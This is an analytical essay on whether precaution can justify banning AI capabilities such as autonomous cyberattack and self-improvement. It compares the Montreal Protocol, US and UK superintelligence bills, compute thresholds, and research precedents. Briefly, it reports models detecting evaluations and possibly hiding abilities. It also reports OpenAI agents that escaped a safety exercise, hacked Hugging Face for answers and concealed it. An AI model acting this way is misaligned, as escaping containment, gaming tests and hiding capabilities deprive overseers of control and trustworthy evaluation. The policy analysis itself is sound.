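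In another invented calculation, let *r* be the unknown risk of disaster without a ban. Assume that a successful ban removes this risk and a failed ban raises it by half. If the ban fails with probability *q*, the risk with the ban is 1.5 × *r* × *q*, which is lower than *r* as long as *q* is below two thirds. If a failed ban would double the risk, *q* has to be below one half. In both cases *r* cancels out, so people who disagree completely about the probability of extinction could still agree on whether to support the ban, if they agreed on how likely it was to fail and how much a failure would raise the risk.

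McGinnis expects a ban to fail. AI gives armies an advantage, so governments will want it, and even a government that tried to stop individuals from researching it would find this very hard. Regulation would therefore result in "empowering the worst nations on earth". McGinnis wants the United States to support research into "friendly" AI instead, partly because friendly systems might help prevent dangerous ones from emerging.

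The point about military rivalry is still serious. The point about individuals is now weaker, at least for the largest models. As Cappelen and colleagues point out, developers train these models on special chips that are scarce and extremely hard to make, so governments might be able to monitor the chips. McGinnis also attributes the fear of extinction to a mistaken belief that AI will share human malevolence, but the fear does not depend on that belief. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a system indifferent to people could still come into conflict with them, because it needs the same scarce resources or resists their attempts to control it.

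Other opponents object to precaution even where a ban would work. *ITIF's Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence (2019)*, by Castro and McLaughlin for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, proposes an "innovation principle" instead. It argues that most innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and deal with specific problems if they occur. The report opposes even a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because the research is dual-use. Much of the software for a driverless tank would also work in a driverless military transport vehicle, and the same algorithms could help civilian cars. *AEI's The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI (2024)*, from the American Enterprise Institute, similarly prefers rules for specific applications to general ones.

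Castro and McLaughlin concede that the precautionary principle suits nuclear power, because a mistake could be catastrophic. Their disagreement with supporters of the self-improvement ban is therefore largely about facts. They treat extinction by AI as nonsense, so they see no reason to compare AI with nuclear power. If the danger is real, their own principle does not apply, because it depends on risks being modest and reversible. Their approach fits the cyberattack ban better, because society can recover from most intrusions and the capability is useful for defence. But waiting for a problem to occur is a poor policy if the first one could be a long national blackout.

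### One model or the whole series?

Even if a ban would work, the precautionary principle may not determine when to adopt it. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argues that the answer depends on how many decisions a government considers together. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last and bring substantial benefits, for example in medicine or public services. Judged alone, such a model does not carry enough risk to trigger precaution, although the whole series may carry far too much. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge each model or the series, so Vredenburgh doubts that it requires, or even permits, a ban on risky AI.

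Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that an ideal application of the principle would require a ban at some point. This year's model makes next year's more likely, and AI becomes harder to stop as people come to depend on it. A government should count these effects as part of the risk of this year's model. If the risk keeps growing, it must eventually exceed the level the principle allows, even if nobody can say exactly when.

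The reply correctly shows that there is a right time for a ban, but not how to recognise it. Legislators are in a better position than Vredenburgh's argument suggests, because a law normally covers a whole class of models, not just the next one. The self-improvement ban also identifies a point in the series, the first model able to improve itself significantly without approval. But a legislature that adds up the risks of the whole series must also add up the benefits, including the protective ones, and Sunstein's objection applies to those totals as it did to a single model.

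Both sides of the exchange expect governments to act late. Cappelen and colleagues observe that a European ban would probably have little effect while the United States and China carried on. In their original article, they think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban than careful reflection. Vredenburgh agrees, but points out that some risks build up without warning, as the weaknesses of banks did before the financial crisis. A regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would also be treating the victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they support using accidents that happen anyway, not causing them. Even so, a government that bans a capability only after an accident has acted later than precaution requires.

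## Can a capability be defined and measured well enough to ban?

A ban needs a clear description of what it prohibits and a way for inspectors to detect violations. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer meets both needs. Its annexes list the controlled substances by chemical name. The first list had five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. A factory owner can look up whether a product is on the list, and a chemist analysing a sample should get the same answer in any country.

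The Montreal Protocol limits quantities of ozone-damaging substances. Each country multiplies the weight of each listed substance by a number that reflects how badly it damages ozone. The number is 1 for CFC-11 and 0.6 for CFC-115, so ten tonnes of CFC-115 count as six. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It originally required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of CFCs from the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s, and later revisions turned the cut into a phase-out. Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check them against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising even though countries had reported almost no production, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

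The two sample bans have no equivalent of a chemical formula to define what is banned or a tonne to measure it. People fill tanks with CFC-11 deliberately, but a developer who trains a model to write and repair software may unintentionally give it the ability to break into networks. That ability is not visible in the model's parameters the way chlorine is detectable in a gas. The wording of the bans also leaves unclear whether supplying one password or restarting a crashed program counts as human help, and how large an improvement must be to count as significant.

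### Inferring an ability from tests

If a model breaks into a test copy of a utility's network, the evaluator knows the model has the ability that the cyberattack ban prohibits. The evaluator learns much less if the model fails.

What a model can do depends on how people run it. It may fail at a task because it had poor instructions, too little time, or no access to a software tool, and somebody else may fix these problems later. A model that seemed to comply with the ban in March could turn out to breach it in June, with its parameters unchanged, because an outsider wrote a better program for running it.

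Tests can also miss a capability that succeeds only rarely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets into the network once in every 200 attempts on average, and that attempts are independent. An evaluator who runs 100 tests has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. More test runs would narrow this gap only if the evaluator could make about as many attempts as a determined attacker.

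A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. A model that can detect a test might hide an ability that it would use elsewhere. A poor score would then be weak evidence of compliance, however many attempts the evaluator made.

Tests can cause the kind of harm they are meant to detect. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to conceal what they were doing. This is better evidence of ability than any simulation, but the cyberattack ban refers to what a model can do, and here a large group of agents acted together.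 A regulator would have to decide whether a model breaches the ban if one copy cannot break into a power grid but a thousand copies can.

The self-improvement ban is harder to test because "significantly" needs a baseline. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, offers one. It treats self-improvement as critical if a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. An inspector could measure that, but only after the improvement had happened. The policy also treats self-improvement as critical if an AI agent surpasses human research scientists. An inspector could look for this sign earlier, but would find it much harder to measure.

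The evaluation organisation METR has measured something similar at another company, Anthropic. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Outsiders can therefore quantify AI's contribution to AI research. But because the company's researchers were working with the models, the estimate does not measure how far a model could improve itself without anyone's approval.

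All this assumes that evaluators have access to the model. According to a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates companies' models only with their consent. A developer that suspected a breach could refuse, so either ban would need inspectors with a legal right of access.

### Why the law mostly bans uses

The International Law Commission faced a related problem when it drafted its articles on preventing transboundary harm. It considered attaching a list of hazardous activities but decided against it. In its commentary on Article 1, the Commission explains that any list would probably be incomplete and would soon go out of date as technology changed. More fundamentally, it says that risk depends mainly on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation, which no general list can capture.

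This reasoning favours use bans. A model that can break into a power grid poses little risk when the company that owns the grid runs it on an isolated computer, but a great deal when a criminal group has it. Someone who knows only what the model can do cannot tell these cases apart.

The Commission makes an exception for certain ultrahazardous activities, such as those in the nuclear field and in outer space. A reactor is dangerous enough for the law to single it out by type, regardless of where it is or how well it is run. A supporter of the self-improvement ban could argue that a model able to improve itself without approval belongs in the same class. That again assumes that no containment is reliable, because with reliable containment the danger would depend more on who ran the model and why. The argument is weaker for the cyberattack ban, which covers models whose danger depends heavily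 on the user. Even where the exception applies, it supports naming a technology in law more than forbidding it. States license reactors and rocket launches, for example.

The Commission left states free to specify activities in their own treaties and legislation, and so far they have mostly specified uses and practices. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits, among other things, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools. For most of these practices, the prohibition covers selling the system, putting it into service and using it. The rule on emotions has an exception for medical and safety purposes, so the same software can be lawful in a clinic and unlawful in an office. An inspector can usually show a breach from contracts, product descriptions and records of use, without finding out everything the system can do. The Act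 does not cover most research and testing done before a system reaches the market.

Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention, on moratoria and bans, is looser. It leaves each party to judge which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the convention does not list any.

### Red lines on behaviour

Some recent proposals refer to capabilities. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a statement launched at the United Nations General Assembly in 2025, urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Nobel laureates, former heads of state and leading AI researchers. It distinguishes red lines on uses, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, from red lines on behaviours, meaning what AI systems can do. The campaign gives examples of both but endorses no specific line, and it leaves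 exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Its examples of red lines on behaviours apply at different stages.

| What the system can do | What the example would prohibit |
|---|---|
| Disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack | Uncontrolled release |
| Help people to develop weapons of mass destruction | Deployment |
| Copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation | Development and deployment |
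| Keep running after people have lost control and want to shut it down | Development |

The campaign's example on self-improvement is almost the same as the self-improvement ban. Its example on cyberattacks is much milder than the cyberattack ban, because a developer could still build the model and keep it, or release it under controls. The examples therefore prohibit creating a model only where the feared harm is a loss of control.

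The cyberattack example also shows how hard it is to fix a threshold. It covers, among other things, finding and exploiting unknown software flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This standard is relevant because the danger depends on whether repairs keep up, but it makes a model's legality depend on how fast other people install updates. The same model could be over the threshold one year and under it the next, whereas a given amount of CFC-11 always measures the same.

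The Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would develop standard audits and independently check compliance. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium, an AI agency's inspectors would have to rely on the kind of tests described above.

### The American bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence at every stage. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as an AI system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026), describes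 a system that "exceeds" human ability. A system that only equals people would meet the "match or exceed" test but not the AP's description. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

The summary's definition includes systems that somebody could easily modify to show these capabilities. This sensibly covers a model that passes its tests and then gains an ability from a better program, but it also requires the developer to predict what other people will manage to do with the model. The alternative criterion, whether a system could disempower humanity, is worse for a prosecutor because nobody can safely test it. The prosecutor would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

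The bill tries to solve this by banning the lesser abilities too. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Both sample bans therefore resemble parts of an actual bill, though the bill's hacking characteristic is broader than the sample cyberattack ban because it isn't limited to critical infrastructure.

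Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use, and quotes the sponsors' own announcement that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The objection is largely right, although a court would want evidence about a particular model rather than an announcement. "Greatly" is open to dispute, and "automate" has no threshold, so a model that automates a modest part of AI research could fall under the ban. The sponsors may not mind, since they also want to pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. In that case, the list does not mark a dangerous point that AI has yet to reach, and the case for the ban has to rest on the danger of existing models.

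Vagueness matters more when the penalty is severe. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a researcher who is unsure whether a model can "greatly accelerate" research would risk prison by continuing to work on it.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in that Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. When asked how that ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. Reason found that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in that bill and is not defined.

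### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI drew up a British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament in September 2026. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines it as a system that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system that could defeat the British police without upending international stability might meet only the bill's definition. One organisation has used two definitions, so two governments negotiating a treaty could easily propose more.

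Like the American bill, the draft relies mainly on precursors. It names four "precursor skills", one of which is the capability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems independently. A system still counts as independent if the people involved play only a nominal part, merely provide resources or access, or carry out steps at the system's direction. Someone who typed in a password on the model's instructions would therefore not make the system any less independent, because that person would not be directing the attack.

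The draft makes it an offence to engage in activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, rather than setting a level of skill that a model may not reach. An improvement is material if an expert in AI evaluation, given the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. Ministers could specify tests and thresholds, but a court would treat the results as evidence, not conclusive proof.

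This approach avoids having to decide how much hacking ability is too much. An evaluator only has to compare a model with its predecessor under the same conditions, which is more reliable than an absolute judgement as long as both models perform equally close to their full ability. But it also makes the offence broad. Even a slight improvement in a weak model could fall within it, and the draft expressly rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. The draft would also require developers to follow prescribed precautions, including filtering their training data and managing other abilities that might carry over into a precursor skill. If a model learns to hack by learning to program, the requirement to manage those other abilities could affect a large part of its training.

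For self-improvement, the British draft prohibits an activity, the intentional pursuit of automated AI research. It defines this as enabling AI systems with "material autonomy" to carry out a substantial part of AI research and development. A system has such autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A developer whose staff genuinely approve every stage would comply with this rule, but would still breach the self-improvement ban if its model *could* do the research without those approvals. The British rule is much easier to enforce, because investigators can look for plans, emails and approval records instead of testing for a hidden ability. But it gives less protection against a model that gains the ability without anyone intending it.

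Under the bill, individuals face up to life imprisonment for developing superintelligence or pursuing automated AI research. The bill is unlikely to pass. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the bill but is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

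### Counting computation

Another way around the problem is to regulate something inspectors can count, such as the additions and multiplications used to train a model. A compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger set at some number of these operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26.

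In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should manage powerful general AI but prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, and that a prohibition needs clear definitions and practical verification. Aguirre would therefore cap computation at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. These caps are the closest thing in AI to an emission limit. Software is easy to copy and move across borders, but the chips that train large models are scarce, so Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium.

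The caps apply during training and operation, before anyone has to establish what a model can do. Evidence of a breach could come from computing records and from the chips. Aguirre describes chips that can verify their location, block connections to chips outside an approved group, or stop after a licensed amount of computation. Many phones already have similar features that block unapproved operating systems. Such chips could let a regulator stop a prohibited training run before there is a finished model to test.

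Most existing thresholds trigger scrutiny instead of a ban. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it takes more than 10^25 operations to train, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. Quiver Quantitative's summary of *S. 2938*, a 2025 US Senate bill, describes a testing programme for "advanced" systems, which the bill defines using a threshold of 10^26 operations.

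Computation is only a stand-in for capability, and a given capability takes less of it as developers find better training methods. Suppose the amount falls threefold a year, close to an estimate the research group Epoch AI published in 2024. After two years, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25, or a ninth of a limit set at 10^26. The rate may have risen since 2024 as AI has taken over more of the research. If training methods improved twice as fast, each year would bring two years' progress at the old rate, and the amount would fall ninefold a year.

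| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed, falling threefold a year | Operations needed, falling ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The limits in the Montreal Protocol don't decay like this, because a tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone however cleverly somebody made it.

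A compute limit also treats all training alike. A large weather-forecasting model could exceed it, while a smaller model trained mainly on cyberattacks could stay below it. A model can also gain ability after training if people give it better tools or let it work on a problem for longer, which is a reason to also limit how fast models run. A compute limit is therefore a rather poor substitute for the cyberattack ban. It suits the self-improvement ban better if only the largest models can do AI research well enough to improve themselves, but that becomes less likely as the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls.

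### Margins, revisions and the burden of proof

If nobody can locate the exact point at which a capability becomes dangerous, supporters of a ban can reasonably propose drawing the legal line well short of it. For example, legislators could prohibit models that can break into ordinary company networks without help, on the assumption that a model will be able to do this before it can black out a city. Evaluators would then be testing for an easier skill, and a moderate error would not be disastrous.

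A margin for computation works in the same way, but it shrinks as the capability comes to require less computation. If legislators set the limit at a tenth of what a dangerous capability now requires, the margin lasts about two years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and about one year if it falls ninefold. Wider margins also prohibit more work that is harmless or protective. The American bill's list of precursors can be read as a very wide margin, and it may cover models that people already use every day.

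Supporters can also point out that thresholds can be changed. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties can tighten the limits on listed substances by a decision that binds all of them, including any that voted against it. Adding a new substance requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The same division would make sense for AI, with a quick procedure for lowering a threshold and a slower one for banning a new kind of capability. The European Commission can already amend the AI Act's threshold without new legislation. Under ControlAI's draft, ministers would have to review their reasons for the prescribed precautions at least every six months, including the evidence that the precautions restrict no more than the danger requires.

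Revising the rules works less well for models that already exist. When the Montreal Protocol's limits tightened, old refrigerators still contained CFCs, but each held a fixed amount. A model whose parameters were published lawfully can be copied any number of times after the law changes. Legislators would also have to decide whether a company may keep a model it trained legally under an earlier threshold. Allowing this would leave the danger in place, but forbidding it would mean developers risk having to destroy expensive work each time the rules change.

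In the most far-reaching reply, supporters argue that developers should bear the burden of proving that a prohibited ability is absent, because they have the model, the training records and usually the best test results. The AI Act contains a mild version of this idea. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue to the Commission that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer faces additional duties but may still release the model, whereas under either sample ban it would have to give the model up.

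Nobody can prove that a model will fail at a task under every possible instruction and with every possible tool. A workable duty would require the developer to show that the model failed specified tests even after skilled evaluators had seriously tried to bring out the ability, including by training the model further. The most important part of the law would then be how much effort it requires from the evaluators. Dangerous models will meet the duty if little effort is required, but requiring unlimited effort would amount to demanding proof of "no harm", which Wiener equated with a ban.

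For self-improvement, locks on chips might give a developer better proof than a test. If the chips in a data centre stop unless a person renews their licence, as in Aguirre's scheme, a model running there can't keep improving itself for long without approval, even if it could elsewhere. An inspector can check the locks much more easily than the limits of the model's ability. But the proof covers only that data centre, and it fails if somebody copies the model to chips without locks.

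## Can precaution forbid research and knowledge?

A government may want to stop research because the experiment itself could do damage, or because its results could help someone do damage later. Adding iron to the sea to test whether algae will absorb more carbon could harm fish even if nobody reads the results. A paper on making a flu virus spread more easily harms nobody on its own, but a reader could use it to start a pandemic.

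The environmental precautionary principle is fairly easy to apply to dangerous experiments. An experiment at sea, for example, has a place, a date and an operator, so a regulator can treat it much like a smelter. The principle is harder to apply to dangerous results, because they cause damage only after somebody reads them and decides to misuse them, so a rule against them has to restrict information. The Trail tribunal limited a smelter's fumes without restricting the publication of research on smelting.

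### Experiments in the sky and the sea

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. Its most disputed form, solar geoengineering, would reflect some sunlight back into space, for example by having aircraft spray particles into the stratosphere. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces a decision on geoengineering that the convention's parties adopted in 2010. Under the decision, governments should ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have properly considered the risks. The decision expressly relies on the precautionary approach, so it is good evidence that precaution can support restricting a whole technology.

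The decision exempts small scientific studies in a controlled setting if scientists need them to gather specific data and have first thoroughly assessed the possible environmental effects. Computer calculations need no exemption because they do not affect biodiversity.

The decision, which campaigners call a moratorium, only "invites" governments to consider guidance according to their national circumstances. According to ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), the parties reaffirmed it in 2012 and again in 2024, when they also urged governments to implement it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology, but not geoengineering, among its scientific topics. The United States has never joined the convention.

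Governments have applied the decision in different ways. Mexico cited the moratorium in 2023 when it announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments, after an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. Two earlier experiments ended for other reasons. According to *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025), a conflict of interest stopped a British one, and a dispute over governing the research stopped one at Harvard.

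Governments have drafted a stricter rule for the sea. In 2012 a private project spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off Canada. The next year the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. It would prohibit fertilising the ocean except for legitimate scientific research, which would need a permit. Researchers would have to submit their plans to peer review and commit to publishing the results, and nobody could profit directly from the experiment.

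The amendment would bind the states that accept it, but it takes effect only after two thirds of the Protocol's parties have done so. By 2025, only a handful of the more than fifty parties had accepted it. Governments have been more willing to accept guidance on geoengineering than an enforceable rule, even one that allows for research.

### Does the duty of prevention cover research?

Some lawyers rely instead on the duty of prevention, which binds every state without a new treaty. Sulyok describes three ways to apply it to solar geoengineering. On the strictest reading, states may not develop a technology whose use would cause significant environmental harm abroad. A moderate reading allows development with safeguards such as disclosure and environmental impact assessment. The weakest lets states go ahead as long as they make reasonable efforts to limit side effects.

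Sulyok rejects the weakest reading because the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened, and finds strong arguments that deploying the technology would be unlawful. The case against research is less certain. Sulyok acknowledges that no court has yet found a breach of the duty where no damage had occurred, and that whether research requires the same care as deployment is an open question. The International Court of Justice has since confirmed that the duty applies to the climate, but did not settle what it means for geoengineering research.

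Most recent proposals also focus on use. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that researchers concluded international law weighs against solar geoengineering. In December 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor experiments. Hundreds of scholars want governments to go further and agree internationally to ban all outdoor experiments and stop funding the technology's development. Even this proposal would not prohibit climate research in general.

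If courts adopted Sulyok's strictest reading, supporters of AI bans could cite it as authority for restricting development. But that reading concerns technologies whose use would inevitably harm other states. Particles released into the stratosphere could alter rainfall in many countries, whereas a company could use a model capable of attacking power grids solely to test its own network.

### The collider lawsuits

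The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva run by the European research organisation CERN, collides particles at very high energies. Before it started in 2008, critics feared that the collisions might create black holes or other objects that would destroy the Earth. They were worried only about the experiment itself, not about anyone misusing the results.

Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, examines the lawsuit that Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner brought in the United States in March 2008 over the Large Hadron Collider. They wanted the court to halt the project, and asked for about four to six months to examine a forthcoming safety review. They argued that the defendants had ignored the European precautionary principle and an American law requiring environmental assessments of major federal actions. The court dismissed the case that September because the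 precautionary principle was not part of American law and the government's contribution to the collider was too small to count as a major federal action. An appeal failed in 2010, partly because Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm".

Cases in Europe failed too. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the launch, but at that point had not yet ruled on a right-to-life claim, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. Physics World reported that a Swiss court dismissed a lawsuit because treaties give CERN immunity.

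A woman in Germany argued that the government, as a member of CERN, had to make sure the experiments used only a "harmless amount" of energy, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the Constitutional Court rejected her case because she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

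Arvidsson writes that no court reportedly reached the merits of these claims. A German appeal court in Münster came close in 2012. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, the court relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports to find that a hazard was impossible given the state of science.

The lawsuits show how hard it is to get a court to stop research on precautionary grounds. They are weaker evidence about what legislators may do, because a parliament can restrict research in its own country without jurisdiction over CERN or a claimant with standing. They also suggest that judges will ask how the feared disaster would happen, which is easier to explain for the cyberattack ban than for the self-improvement ban.

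Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

It is very hard to show that a risk is so low, because the safety argument may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about the collider in 2010. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000. The overall risk is then at least one in a million, ten times Price's limit, however small the risk would be if the argument were sound.

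This is a good reason to check safety reviews carefully, but it isn't enough to decide whether to ban the research, since almost any unfamiliar experiment would fail such a strict test.

### Viruses and their recipes

Research that makes pathogens more dangerous raises both kinds of concern, because the altered pathogen might escape and the published method might help someone make it. In 2011, a research group in the Netherlands and another in the United States reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets.

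The US government asked two journals to remove key details from the papers. Arvidsson cites an analysis by John Kraemer and Lawrence Gostin, who found the request lawful because the government used no legal force, undue inducements or penalties. Trying to stop publication by law could have violated the constitutional right to free speech. The government's advisers later changed their minds, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

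The Dutch government went further and required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the paper abroad. Fouchier obtained the licence, and a court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful. Export control is a possible legal way to restrict dangerous knowledge, but this case left its limits unclear.

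Governments have found it easier to restrict the experiments. In October 2014 the United States stopped new funding for certain work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials could make exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security. They used the pause to assess risks and benefits, and in December 2017 they replaced it with case-by-case review. In May 2025 an executive order again paused federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials wrote a new policy, and ended funding for it in countries such as China and Iran.

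Funding rules have less effect on researchers who do not depend on public money. The largest AI developers raise most of their money privately, so a similar funding pause would affect university laboratories much more than the companies that train the most capable models.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules of life exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists estimated in *Science* that it would take at least a decade.

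Scientists warned that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that viruses and other natural enemies might be unable to attack them. The bacteria could therefore spread widely and cause fatal infections in many species. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support research aimed at creating them. Under these recommendations, researchers could still make individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could become long-lasting medicines.

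This call by scientists is not binding. It has some moral authority because several of its authors had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. Scientists have since disagreed about where research should stop on the way to a complete organism. For example, a mirror-image ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins) could help produce medicines, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium.

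The call is the closest of these precedents to a capability ban. It covers making the organism as well as releasing it, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed. Unlike the other precedents, it does not allow a small, contained version of the dangerous thing. The table shows how each approach would apply to the two sample bans.

| Approach | Models able to attack infrastructure | Models able to improve themselves |
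|---|---|---|
| 2010 geoengineering decision | Small studies on isolated computers, after a risk assessment | Small studies on isolated computers, after a risk assessment |
| London Protocol amendment | A permit for non-commercial research with published results | A permit for non-commercial research with published results |
| US funding pause of 2014 | Public grants stop, but privately funded work continues | Public grants stop, but privately funded work continues |
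| Call on mirror bacteria | Nobody builds the model, but work on finding single flaws continues | Nobody builds the model, but work on AI tools that assist human researchers continues |

The condition about publishing works badly for AI. In marine research, requiring publication makes it harder to pass off a commercial project as science. But publishing everything about an attack model could help attackers build their own.

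Only the last approach resembles the sample bans. Mirror bacteria are easier to give up than either AI capability because nobody uses them, their benefits so far are modest, and a chemist can define them precisely. The skills used in the banned cyberattacks already help people protect software, and AI already speeds up the research that the self-improvement ban would partly restrict.

### Is a training run an experiment or a result?

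Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it performs better. When the model only predicts the next word in stored text, training has little effect outside the data centre beyond its use of electricity and water. But developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. If the computers used for this are connected to the internet, a model could attack a real network during training. The OpenAI agents that escaped a safety exercise and hacked another company showed that running a model can be a dangerous experiment.

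The fear behind the self-improvement ban is mainly that a process will escape control while it is running. A developer might intend to stop the run after a week but find that the model has already copied itself elsewhere. Precaution suits this danger fairly well because the run has an operator and a location, and a government can require isolation and assessment before it starts.

The cyberattack ban mostly concerns the finished model, which is neither an experiment nor knowledge in the ordinary sense. Legally, the model has more in common with an altered virus in a laboratory freezer, because it can be locked away, destroyed or stolen. Restricting who may hold it is therefore closer to laboratory safety law than to censorship, as long as all the copies stay under control.

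A published training method is dangerous, but readers still need data, skill and a great deal of computing power before they can harm anyone with it, so limits on computation could delay them. Publishing a finished model's parameters removes most of that work, because readers get the model itself rather than instructions for making it.

The sample bans cover research that forms part of developing a prohibited model. It is unclear from their wording whether a theorist who publishes a method without training anything would violate them. If so, the bans restrict speech as well as a hazardous activity, and environmental precaution offers hardly any precedent for restricting speech.

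### What is different about knowledge?

A factory can limit the amount of a chemical in the environment by no longer releasing it, but a laboratory that stops distributing a paper does not reduce the number of copies, because readers can easily make more. Even deleting every file would not make people forget a method they had already understood.

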